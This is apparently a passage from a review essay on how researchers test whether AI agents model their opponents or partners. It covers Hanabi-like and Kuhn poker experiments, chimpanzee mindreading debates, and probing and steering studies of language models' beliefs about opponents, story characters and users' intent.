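When Ruhdorfer and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the success rate fell by 88.5% on average. They also built a position in which an agent could complete a group of blue cards only by drawing an inference from its partner's last move. They ranked every available action by the probability the agent gave it, with rank 1 the most likely. In the better of two agents, the move that required the inference had an average rank of 86.5, compared with 13.8 for a move that needed only memory of the agent's own cards and 30.3 for moves that put different colours together. The agents therefore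 preferred a mistake to the move that required modelling the partner.

These agents were generally weak players and hardly ever ended a game early and won, even with familiar partners. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) trained much stronger agents for two-player games with nine cards in an expanded study, *The Yōkai Learning Environment*. These agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at. Each method had 12 training runs, and an unfamiliar partner was an agent trained by the same method in another run.

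| Training method | Score, own partner | Score, unfamiliar partner | Early endings that won, own partner | Early endings that won, unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 90% | 75% |

High-entropy training rewards agents for keeping their choices varied. Other-Play shows each agent a randomly recoloured and rotated board, so they can't agree on conventions such as putting blue on the left. Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. In Hanabi, another cooperative card game, versions of these methods have scored almost as well with strangers as with familiar partners. In 25 games without the memory aid, five human players averaged 5.7 points and won every game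 they ended early, but the sample is too small for more than a rough comparison.

Agents trained by ordinary self-play ended 89% of games early with their own partners but only 35% with strangers. They may have noticed that they couldn't interpret a stranger's moves, or the stranger's play may have produced fewer of the arrangements that usually made them end the game. They lost half of the games they ended early with strangers, so if the agents were being cautious, they weren't cautious enough.

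A drop in performance with unfamiliar partners shows that an agent fails to revise its expectations when a partner behaves differently. The agent may still have an accurate model of the partner it trained with and apply it to everyone. Good performance with unfamiliar partners can be equally ambiguous, because training can remove private conventions and leave a style of play that suits almost any partner, with no estimate of who the partner is.

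Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained linear probes on the memories of the 2026 agents to predict card colours. Accuracy was above chance with familiar partners and lower with strangers, and they report the same pattern when they separate cards the agent had seen from cards it hadn't. This is consistent with the agents failing to infer colours from a stranger's moves. But the probes' training data came from games between familiar partners, so accuracy with strangers may also have dropped because the activations were unfamiliar to the probes.

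### A switch in the middle of a match

Changing the opponent's strategy without warning tests whether the agent keeps revising its estimate of the opponent. An equilibrium player won't react, but a modeller will keep playing its best response to the old strategy for a while, then move to the best response to the new one. Ostrow and colleagues found that their network adapted to a new opponent within about 20 steps.

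Whether 20 steps is fast depends on how quickly an ideal Bayesian learner could identify the opponent from the same evidence. Some of the matching-pennies opponents repeated a pattern of up to six choices. Two such sequences that agree for ten consecutive steps must be identical, so a learner that knows it faces such a pattern can identify it with certainty after at most ten choices. Opponents that choose partly at random take longer to identify. The 20 steps are an average over several kinds of opponent, so they don't show how close the network came to the ideal for any one kind.

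In Kuhn poker, a learner's odds that it is facing the frequent bluffer typically grow by about 19% per hand against that opponent, reaching about 5,000 to 1 after 50 hands. If the opponent then becomes the rare bluffer, the odds shrink by about 12% per hand, and the learner needs around 67 hands to start folding. That learner is a bad benchmark because it assumes opponents never change. If it allows a 1 in 50 chance of a switch before every hand, its odds can never exceed 49 to 1, and it starts folding after at most about 29 hands on average. The benchmark should assume the switching rate that the agent met in training.

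An agent can also adapt suspiciously quickly. The reactive agent that goes by how the opponent played its last J changes its own play as soon as the opponent passes with J, well before the evidence justifies it. It therefore plays worse in the long stretches without a switch, when it folds to the frequent bluffer half the time. Researchers should measure both how soon an agent changes its play and how steadily it plays before and after.

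### The same estimate with different stakes

An agent may have learned to call opponents who bluff a lot without having an estimate of their bluffing rate that it could use for anything else. Changing the payoffs can reveal this, because the same estimate then requires a different action. If a bet in Kuhn poker is b chips, calling risks b to win 2 + b and breaks even when the probability that the opponent holds J is b/(2 + 2b). The table shows the correct play with Q if the opponent bluffs at the same rate at every bet size. The constant bluffer always bets with J.

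| Opponent | Probability of J after a bet | Bet of 0.1 (needs 1/22) | Bet of 1 (needs 1/4) | Bet of 4 (needs 2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare bluffer | 1/11 | call | fold | fold |
| Frequent bluffer | 1/3 | call | call | fold |
| Constant bluffer | 1/2 | call | call | call |

Reproducing the table requires an agent to respond to both the opponent and the bet size. An agent that has learned only which opponents to call, or only to fold to large bets, cannot do this. An agent that models its opponent can, provided it has learned how bet size affects the odds it needs.

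An agent trained on every combination of opponent and bet size could have memorised a response to each, so the researcher should leave some combinations out of training. For example, the agent might meet the rare and constant bluffers at all three bet sizes but the frequent bluffer only at a bet of 1. Leaving out a bet size altogether would make the test unfair, because an agent can model its opponent well and still misplay a bet size it has never seen.

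### What the opponent has not seen

The last test concerns what the opponent knows. The researcher changes something while the opponent can't see it, such as the location of the food, and checks whether the agent expects the opponent to act on outdated information. An agent that models its opponent will go for the food in its new place, because it expects the opponent to go to the old one. A reactive agent that keeps away from food near an opponent will make the same choice whether or not the opponent saw the move.

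The best-known experiments of this kind were on chimpanzees. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes how Hare, Call and Tomasello placed a subordinate and a dominant animal on opposite sides of an enclosure with food hidden behind one of two barriers. The subordinate always watched the food being hidden and got a head start. It was more likely to get the food if the dominant's door was closed while the food was hidden, or if the experimenter closed that door and then moved the food.

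*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) trained agents on a simplified version of this task. The agent shares a grid with one piece of food and a dominant that can see the half of the board in front of it. Eating the food earns 1,000 points if the dominant can't see it and loses 1,000 if it can. The best agents, which perceived and moved relative to their own position and direction, ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where eating was correct and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it was not. Linear probes could also decode whether the dominant saw the food, most accurately in the middle layers and the recurrent memory.

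These results don't separate modelling from reaction. The dominant's position and direction and the food's position fully determine whether the dominant can see the food, and the agent can observe all three. When Labash and colleagues trained a similar network without memory on labelled starting positions, it learned to tell whether the dominant could see the food almost perfectly from a map of the board. The dominant had no hidden goal, and nothing changed out of its sight. If we replaced it with a lamp that lit half the board and penalised the agent for eating illuminated food, the task would be the same. Heyes recommends inanimate controls like this for animal experiments.

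Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents trained for thousands of episodes on this one task, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training. They call the agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking, below the usual level 1, which means knowing what someone else can see. A simple extension would be to put a wall between the dominant agent and the food, without further training. An agent that learned to avoid food in front of the dominant would still stay away, while an agent that estimates what the dominant sees would eat it.

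Animal research also shows how a hidden-event test can mislead. A dominant chimpanzee that knows where the food is will probably run for it faster, and Heyes points out that the subordinate may be reacting to this behaviour rather than to the dominant's knowledge. With artificial agents, the researcher can remove this cue by freezing the opponent until the agent has committed to an action.

An agent can also learn during the test. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees first learned to trust a trainer who was present when food was hidden rather than one who was absent. Then both trainers were present, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer who could see, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they had probably learned a new cue during the test. An agent with memory can do the same even when its weights are frozen,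 so the first decision in each new situation is the one to measure.

### The logical problem

Chimpanzee researchers have argued for decades about whether any test like this could succeed. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) begin their argument in *Chimpanzee minds* by observing that nobody perceives a mental state directly. If a subordinate chimpanzee concludes that a dominant has seen the food, it must base this on something observable, such as the dominant having been present and facing the right way. But the subordinate could behave the same way without drawing that conclusion, by learning that dominants who were present and facing the food usually go after it.

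Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls can't show whether an animal infers mental states or only responds to observable cues. If a new dominant replaces the one that watched the food being hidden, the subordinate may think that the newcomer doesn't know where the food is, or just that the newcomer wasn't there when it was hidden. Any control that gives the animal a new reason to infer a mental state also gives it a new observable cue. This has become known as the logical problem.

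Povinelli and Vonk propose a test to separate modelling from reactive exploitation, adapted from an earlier suggestion by Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and can beg from either. She has never seen anyone wear a bucket before, so she has no rule about how wearers act. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has probably used her own experience to work out what that person can see.

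The philosopher Robert Lurz has objected that tests of this kind have the same flaw. The chimpanzee might have learned from wearing the red bucket that its wearer can't respond to what is in front of them, and applied this to other people without thinking about what they can see.

The bucket test would be easy to run in a simulator. The agent would wear a red visor that blanks its observation and a blue one that doesn't, and would later meet rivals wearing them. It would have to practise with the visors when no other agents are present, because in games against copies of itself it would see how other wearers behave. If the agent takes contested food more often from rivals in red visors than from rivals in blue ones on the first encounter, no trained response to a rival's visor can explain the difference.

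Heyes thinks the logical problem has been exaggerated in one respect, because critics can invent a behavioural rule to explain any result, and most of these rules have no evidence behind them. She wants alternative explanations to mindreading that are based on what is known about learning. Researchers who study artificial agents can also build these alternatives. Using the same games the agent was trained on, they can train one network without memory and another that remembers only the last few events, then give both the same test as the agent. If either network passes, the test doesn't distinguish modelling from reaction.

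### Whiten's reply and the view from inside

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, answers that a mindreader uses an intervening variable, a single internal state that links many observations to many actions, an idea Heyes describes in detail. An animal may see a rival hide food, see it watch someone else hide food, or see it watch another animal glance at the hiding place. All three can produce the same state, "this rival knows where the food is", which then affects whether the animal races for the food, pretends that the place is empty, or calls out to a friend.

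Without a variable for what the rival knows, the animal would need a separate link from every observation to every action. With three observations and three actions, that is nine links, compared with six if the variable connects them. With ten of each, it is 100 compared with 20. If an animal with the variable learns that a new cue means the rival knows, all the related actions should change at once, even those it has never performed after that cue. An animal without the variable would have to learn each new link separately.

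Heyes has two objections to this test. The new cue may resemble an old one, so the animal responds to the resemblance, or the two cues may have occurred together in the past, so that seeing one brings the other to mind. Povinelli and Vonk would add that a single variable might represent only a category of behaviour, such as "was facing the food". They accept that chimpanzees have intervening variables, but ask whether any of these variables represent mental states.

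Part of the dispute is about simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out the philosopher Elliott Sober's version, in which both accounts begin with the dominant's behaviour and the subordinate's beliefs about that behaviour. The mindreading account has one more step, the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind. Clatterbuck, who treats the two accounts as causal models, argues that criteria for balancing simplicity against fit can show the advantages of intervening variables but don't provide a way to test for them. Call and Tomasello (2008) rely instead on the range of evidence. They concede that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment, but point out that many experiments, each with a new problem, investigate the same mental state.

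Some of this dispute doesn't apply to game-playing agents. An estimate of how often an opponent bluffs is an estimate of its policy, so it counts as an opponent model whether or not it includes the idea of an intention to deceive. Researchers still have to determine whether the agent has one such estimate or many separate links between observations and responses. They can examine the agent's internals to find out, which primatologists can't do with the animals they study.

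In Kuhn poker, an agent can learn in two ways that its opponent has bluffed. The opponent may show a J after betting, or it may bet while the agent holds K, which reveals a bluff before any card is shown because these opponents never bet with Q. Each cue multiplies the odds that the opponent is the frequent bluffer by five. The researcher can find the direction in the agent's memory that changes after a J is shown, then check whether a bet against K moves the memory in the same direction. If it does, swapping that part of the memory between matches should change the agent's calls at every bet size, as in the table of stakes. There would be no reason to expect this if the agent had only learned separate links between cues and responses. Ordinary Kuhn poker doesn't allow this second test, because whether to call with Q is the agent's only decision that depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

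Ostrow and colleagues came close to this with their matching-pennies network. A linear classifier identified the kind of training opponent with 95% accuracy after 20 steps and 100% after 50, and it still worked after 450 steps against other opponents. They then moved the network's memory, within the classifier's subspace, from the position for one kind of opponent to that for another. Reward fell to chance, although the edit was perpendicular to the network's readout directions and so could affect choices only indirectly.

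They conclude that the representation of the opponent contributes causally to performance. But they measured only the loss of reward, and didn't compare it with the loss from an equally large edit in a random direction. General damage to the memory could therefore explain the result. A stronger test would check whether the edited network starts playing the strategy that would beat the substituted opponent. If the edit moves the memory to the position for an opponent that repeats "left, left, right", the network's next choices should follow that pattern, even while the real opponent does something else.

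## Language-model agents in games with hidden information

A recurrent agent keeps its record of a match in its activations, but a language-model agent usually rereads the record before every move. A program writes the rules and the match history into a prompt, and the model continues the text with an action. A researcher can therefore change the history by editing a few lines of the prompt. The researcher can also ask the model to estimate what the opponent holds, or write an estimate into the prompt and see whether the model acts on it.

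A language model can have an internal belief, which a probe decodes from its activations, and a verbal belief, which it gives when asked. The two can differ, and the model's action may fit neither. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu compare both beliefs and the action in three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They use "belief" in the game-theoretic sense of a probability distribution over a hidden variable, which they say need not match what philosophers mean by the word.

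### Probing the model and asking it

The experiments used three kinds of game. In the matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time for up to 30 rounds, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the prompt doesn't reveal. The version of Kuhn poker has three players, twenty cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of sixteen words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

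The internal probes were linear and used the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. To get the verbal belief, the researchers gave the model the same text followed by a question about the hidden variable.

| Game | Hidden variable | Test games | What the prompt contains | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Opponent's strategy | 800 | Opponent's past actions | Internal |
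| Matrix game | Equilibrium strategies | 800 | Payoffs | Internal |
| Poker | Opponent's card | 400 | Own card and the betting | Internal |
| The Chameleon | Secret word | 230 | Clues and the word list | Verbal |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 230 | Clues and the secret word | Internal |

The internal probes also clearly beat random guessing and a baseline that always gives the most common value. The secret word is an exception because the researchers didn't train a probe for it. They compared the model's activations with its own numerical representations of the sixteen words, so this result is only weak evidence about what a trained probe could find.

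The comparison between internal and verbal beliefs isn't quite fair. In the matrix games, the probes were trained on about 2,600 games labelled with the right answer, while the model answered with no examples. A probe can learn from its training games how often each strategy occurs, or which cards these opponents tend to bet with. Some of its advantage may come from this training rather than from better information in the activations. A fairer test would fit a small correction to the verbal answers on the same training games before comparing the two.

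### What counting already reveals

Random and majority guesses are weak baselines for a model that has the whole history in front of it. In the matrix games, the opponent never changes its strategy, so anyone can estimate the strategy by counting. If every probability of playing A is equally likely at the start, and the opponent has played A in k of n rounds, the expected probability is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

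An opponent that has played A in six of eight rounds therefore has an estimated probability of 0.7 of playing A again. A probe that recovers this number shows that the model has kept a tally of the opponent's moves. The tally could support an opponent model, but it is much less than a representation of what the opponent wants.

Sobotka and colleagues address part of this problem in an appendix, where they train a linear predictor on the raw game information. It predicts the opponent's strategy almost as well as the internal probe does, but it stays near chance for the equilibrium strategies and for the opponent's type, which the next experiment introduces. They conclude that the activations contain a processed estimate and not just a copy of the prompt.

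That conclusion is reasonable, but a linear predictor is a weak baseline, as it was for the three agents and their landmarks. The counting formula would be a stronger baseline and takes very little compute.

The researchers tested for the equilibrium before any rounds had been played, when it follows from the payoffs alone. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the model has done some of the game's arithmetic, but not that it models its opponent.

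### More steps and longer matches

The experiments on the opponent's type are closer to real inference because the model has to work out from past actions which of two types described in the prompt it faces. In the one-step version, the prompt gives each type's probability of playing A. In the two-step version, each type has different probabilities for red and blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gives only each type's payoffs, so the model must first work out how each type would play in equilibrium.

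The internal probes for the larger models were more than 75% accurate with one step and less than 65% accurate with two. With three steps, accuracy either fell further or levelled off, in some cases close to chance (50%). Sobotka and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine steps that the models can do separately.

The ideal posterior shows how much of the fall comes from the games themselves. In the example prompt for one step, the types play A with probability 0.28 and 0.63. If they are equally likely beforehand, an ideal observer identifies the type correctly about 85% of the time after eight rounds. In the two-step example, the types play A in red rounds with probability 0.82 and 0.05, and the ideal observer is right 98% of the time after four red rounds. In the three-step example, the payoffs give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.70, and the ideal observer is right about 72% of the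 time after eight rounds.

If these examples are typical, the drop in probe accuracy from one step to two is a real failure, because the two-step games are easier for an ideal observer. But the three-step games reveal less about the opponent, which partly explains the low accuracy there. One example of each kind isn't enough to tell how large this effect is. The researchers could calculate the highest accuracy an ideal observer could reach in each test game and report the probes' accuracy relative to it.

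The models chose the best response to the opponent's true type less often in two-step games than in one-step games. The larger models chose it much more often in three-step games than in two-step games, even though the type was hardest to decode there. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that in the three-step games the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions and the payoffs, without working out the type. That would be reactive exploitation that happens to work well.

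They also checked whether the beliefs change correctly as evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, each new action a should shift the log-odds between two types z and z′ by

Λ = ln(π_z(a) / π_z′(a)),

where π_z(a) is the probability that type z plays a. With the types that play A 63% and 28% of the time, each A should add 0.81 to the log-odds of the first and each B should subtract 0.67. The researchers computed the correlation between these ideal shifts and the actual ones, as well as the slope of the line relating them. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5.

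Early in a match, Llama's internal beliefs moved by about the right amount and followed Bayes' rule much better than its verbal beliefs did. Later the internal beliefs moved too little, and their correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The probe could account for some of this, because a probe that has learned only to name the right type may not track log-odds well once one type is very likely. It can't account for all of it, because the verbal beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule and involve no trained probe.

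### From belief to action

To test whether the models used the decoded estimates, the researchers steered the models along the probe's weights and measured how the action probabilities changed. For each trial, they also ran the model on a game where the hidden variable actually had the target value. Steering succeeded if it brought the model's play closer to its play in that game, which should happen half the time by chance.

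In the matrix games, it succeeded in about 70% of 300 trials. In poker, gpt-oss succeeded in about 50% of 200 trials. All three models were near chance in The Chameleon, but the steering vector for that game came from the untrained word representations and was probably poor. It is also possible that the models use the estimate along some other direction, as in Cao's corridor experiment.

Writing the estimate into the prompt avoids the question of direction. The written estimate influenced the models' actions more than their own internal beliefs did, but it didn't reliably earn them more points. The models often can't turn an estimate into the best action even when it is in plain text, so their difficulty isn't only that the estimate fails to reach the part of the network that chooses the action.

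Sobotka and colleagues call this the belief–action gap and measure it in payoffs. For each matrix game, they calculated the best response to the belief that the probe decoded and compared its payoff with the model's own. The best response did better in about 95% of games. For Llama, it captured 96.2% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. Llama's own payoff was only 34.4% of the way from that of random play to that of optimal play. If the stakes were equal in every game, a player would get that result by choosing the better action about two-thirds of the time.

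The 95% includes tiny gains, because the model gives some probability to both actions while the best response always picks one. But the researchers report the same conclusion when they replace the model's probabilities with its most likely action.

Most of the lost payoff probably has little to do with the opponent, however. The probing experiments used payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. In half of such games, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the example prompt, B earns the model 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if it plays B, while A earns 4.2 and 4.4, so the model should always play B and needs no information about the opponent.

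With payoffs and opponents drawn as in the probing experiments, a player can cover about 87% of the distance from random to optimal play while ignoring the history. It only has to assume that the opponent plays A half the time and pick the action with the higher average payoff. If the payoff comparison used games of the same kind, about four-fifths of what Llama lost could be recovered with no information about the opponent, so the loss would mainly be a failure to compare four payoffs. A better test of whether the models use their beliefs would include only games in which the best action depends on the opponent's strategy.

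The models were also consistently biased towards particular action letters, which explains part of their poor play. The prompt lists action A before action B, so a preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for whatever comes first. Researchers can separate the two by reversing the order of the actions and, in another run, giving them different names. They need to do this before interpreting any steering result, since a vector that pushes the model towards A will seem to work whenever A is the predicted action.

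### Stated beliefs at every decision

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored the beliefs that models stated against a calculated posterior, without looking inside the models. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo 12B in five small games, including ordinary Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. The version without memory covered about 1.2 million decisions. After each action, they asked the model in a separate prompt for the probability of each possible hidden state. This prompt gave the same game situation but left out the action the model had just chosen.

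Kingston and colleagues scored the models' answers by their total variation distance from the posterior against an equilibrium opponent. If you hold Q in Kuhn poker and face a bet, that posterior gives K a probability of 0.75, so a model that answers fifty-fifty is 0.25 away. Over all the games whose scores they considered valid, the three models averaged between 0.25 and 0.29, while always answering with equal probabilities would have scored 0.34 to 0.35. But a program that always repeated the odds from before any play was closer to the posterior than any of the models.

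This posterior is the right target only for the opponent that plays the equilibrium. Another of the four opponents always bets, so its bet reveals nothing about its card and the right answer is fifty-fifty, which the score would count as an error of 0.25. Kingston and colleagues say that the posterior is only a benchmark for the three opponents that don't play the equilibrium, and they prompt the model to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit. The test therefore measures how well the model reasons about an ideal opponent, not whether it has noticed anything about the one it faces.

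They then checked whether each action was a best response to the belief the model had stated. The models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on best responses. A player choosing at random would pick one about 37% of the time, since several actions are often equally good. In the games where a model's choice varied with the situation, agreement between its actions and its stated beliefs was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen, 17 above for Mistral, and 4 below for OLMo.

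Comparison with the chance level showed that 39% was not evidence of even weak consistency. It also helped reveal that some models weren't responding to the game at all. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where equilibrium play varied with the situation, the model chose the same action every time it had the same options. Some of this constancy came from always taking the model's most likely answer. When the researchers allowed slightly random answers, the number of completely constant combinations fell from 16 to 5, out of the 46 in which they could judge constancy.

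Reversing the order of the actions gave results that suggested a preference for particular labels in most games, but no evidence of a preference for either labels or positions in Liar's Dice.

The belief prompt described an unexploitable opponent, whereas the action prompt didn't describe the opponent at all, so a model could state one belief and act sensibly on another. Kingston and colleagues regard this as the main alternative explanation for the inconsistency and plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts. The matrix-game study also measured something different. It decoded good beliefs that the models failed to benefit from, while the stated beliefs in this study were poor to begin with.

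The most relevant result for opponent modelling is null. In some runs, the prompt included a summary of earlier hands, with or without a transcript of recent ones. None of the 30 combinations of model, game and type of memory gave clear evidence that play moved closer to the best response over successive hands, as it should have if a model learned about its opponent. With the fullest memory, stated beliefs were also slightly further from the posterior. Where memory made a model's actions more varied, the longer prompt may only have disturbed a fixed habit. The researchers didn't test a prompt of equal length with irrelevant text, which could have ruled this out.

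### What a character in a story believes

Some of the evidence cited for opponent modelling in language models comes from stories, not games. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on short texts about people who may or may not have seen something change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. In the last sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't.

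A statement follows the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." One set of probes predicted whether the statement is true for a reader who knows everything, and another whether it is true for Noor. The probes used the output of single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In Mistral, probes on many heads predicted the reader's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

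The reader's view is easier to decode because it depends only on whether the statement matches what is in the jug at the end. Noor's view depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap. "Almond" is true for her if she saw it and false if she didn't, and "oat" is the reverse. A linear probe can decode her view only if the network has already combined these two facts, as with the rival whose goal depends on both its flag and its starting side.

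Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads and asked the model what the character believes. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on stories where the character saw the change, on stories where the character didn't, and on both versions of the same story.

| Direction added | Saw the change | Didn't see it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
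| Statement true for the character | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Statement false for the reader | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| True for the character and false for the reader | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's own belief had almost no effect, although probes could decode that belief. The joint direction had the largest effect, but it represents disagreement between the character and the reader. Pushing the model towards disagreement helped when the character had missed something and hurt when the character hadn't, as one would expect.

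Steering DeepSeek along the joint direction raised its accuracy from 47% to 74% on stories where the character hadn't seen the change and lowered it from 73% to 63% on the others. But the share of stories where it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering hardly helped it tell the two cases apart. For Mistral, that share nearly doubled, so the direction did more than make the model favour one answer.

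Zhu and colleagues also applied the joint direction, which they had found in stories about what a character saw, to stories in which the model has to infer a character's belief from the character's actions. Mistral's accuracy on characters with false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. This is the closest of their tasks to opponent modelling, and the models did worst on it without steering.

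In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to models that process video. They made 1,296 pairs of short videos and texts in which two agents move between three rooms on a grid and a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes on many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers to the last, distinguished correct accounts of an agent's perspective from incorrect ones. They report that moving the activations of the best heads along the probes' directions clearly improved the models' answers.

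Li and colleagues' labels make the result harder to interpret. They labeled an example "true" if both the perspective and the belief were right, and "false" otherwise. A probe trained on these labels may detect whether a description is consistent with the events, which would help with many questions that aren't about minds. They also used only 148 examples to train and validate the probes, then picked the best heads from several hundred, so some of the chosen heads may have scored well by chance.

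Even a perfect result on these tasks wouldn't show whether an agent models its opponent. The story usually says what the character saw, the character doesn't react to the model, and the model gains nothing by predicting correctly. An agent in a game has to form its estimate of an opponent from moves that may be meant to deceive it, then choose an action whose value depends on that estimate. The steering experiments changed answers to questions about beliefs but didn't test whether the same directions would change a bet or a bid, which would be a simple experiment with the same models.

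### What a speaker wants

In ordinary conversation, the other agent is the user, and a language model's replies should depend on what the user is trying to do. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models respond to a speaker's intent as well as they encode it. In each message, the speaker shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. Only the opening sentence differed between the two versions.

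The dataset had 120 messages, with eight phrasings of each intent. Linear probes trained on seven phrasings and tested on the eighth identified the intent perfectly in all six models, while a classifier that used only the words in the message was at chance. This baseline is weaker than it seems, because it can't match "flaws" in one phrasing to "weaknesses" in another. A classifier that uses a simple numerical measure of word similarity would better test how much the model adds. When the opening sentence only implied the intent, for instance by calling the object a birthday present, the probes were 87–95% accurate, compared with 65% for the word-only classifier.

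The models didn't always act on the intent. The table shows how often, when people wanted recognition, the models gave it without unwanted feedback, before and after Kwon steered them along a direction closely related to the probe's.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
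| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had much room to improve. On the two smaller Qwen models, none of 48 random vectors of the same length had as large an effect as the learned direction. But this comparison can't show whether the direction encodes intent or a related habit in how the models reply.

Kwon addresses this by comparing the steering direction with a direction that separates replies containing feedback from other replies. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13. But when Kwon applied the same steering to replies to speakers who had asked for criticism, feedback fell from 77% to 7% of replies in one of the two smaller Qwen models and from 80% to 12% in the other. Steering at that strength therefore overrides the speaker's explicit request, whatever the direction encodes.

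In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 100% accuracy at layer 24, but steering there raised the share of suitable replies only from 65% to 67%. Steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. An estimate can therefore be easy to decode well before the layer where changing it has much effect on the output, which is another reason to steer at several layers. Kwon notes that there was no feature that models do act on to compare, so the same delay might occur for those features too.

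Telling the model in the prompt what the speaker wanted worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. In the matrix games, by contrast, putting a belief in the prompt changed the models' actions but did not reliably change their payoffs. Choosing a best response in those games requires the model to multiply payoffs by probabilities, a kind of calculation it does not need in order to offer recognition to someone who wants it.

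Kwon worked alone, used invented messages, and chose the steering layer for four of the six models using the same messages used to measure the effect. On a different pair of intents, whether a speaker wants sympathy or a solution, probes still recovered the intent with 71–86% accuracy, but random vectors changed the replies as much as the learned direction. The speaker isn't an opponent, and some people who want recognition might also welcome a suggestion, so no payoff makes one reply the best response.
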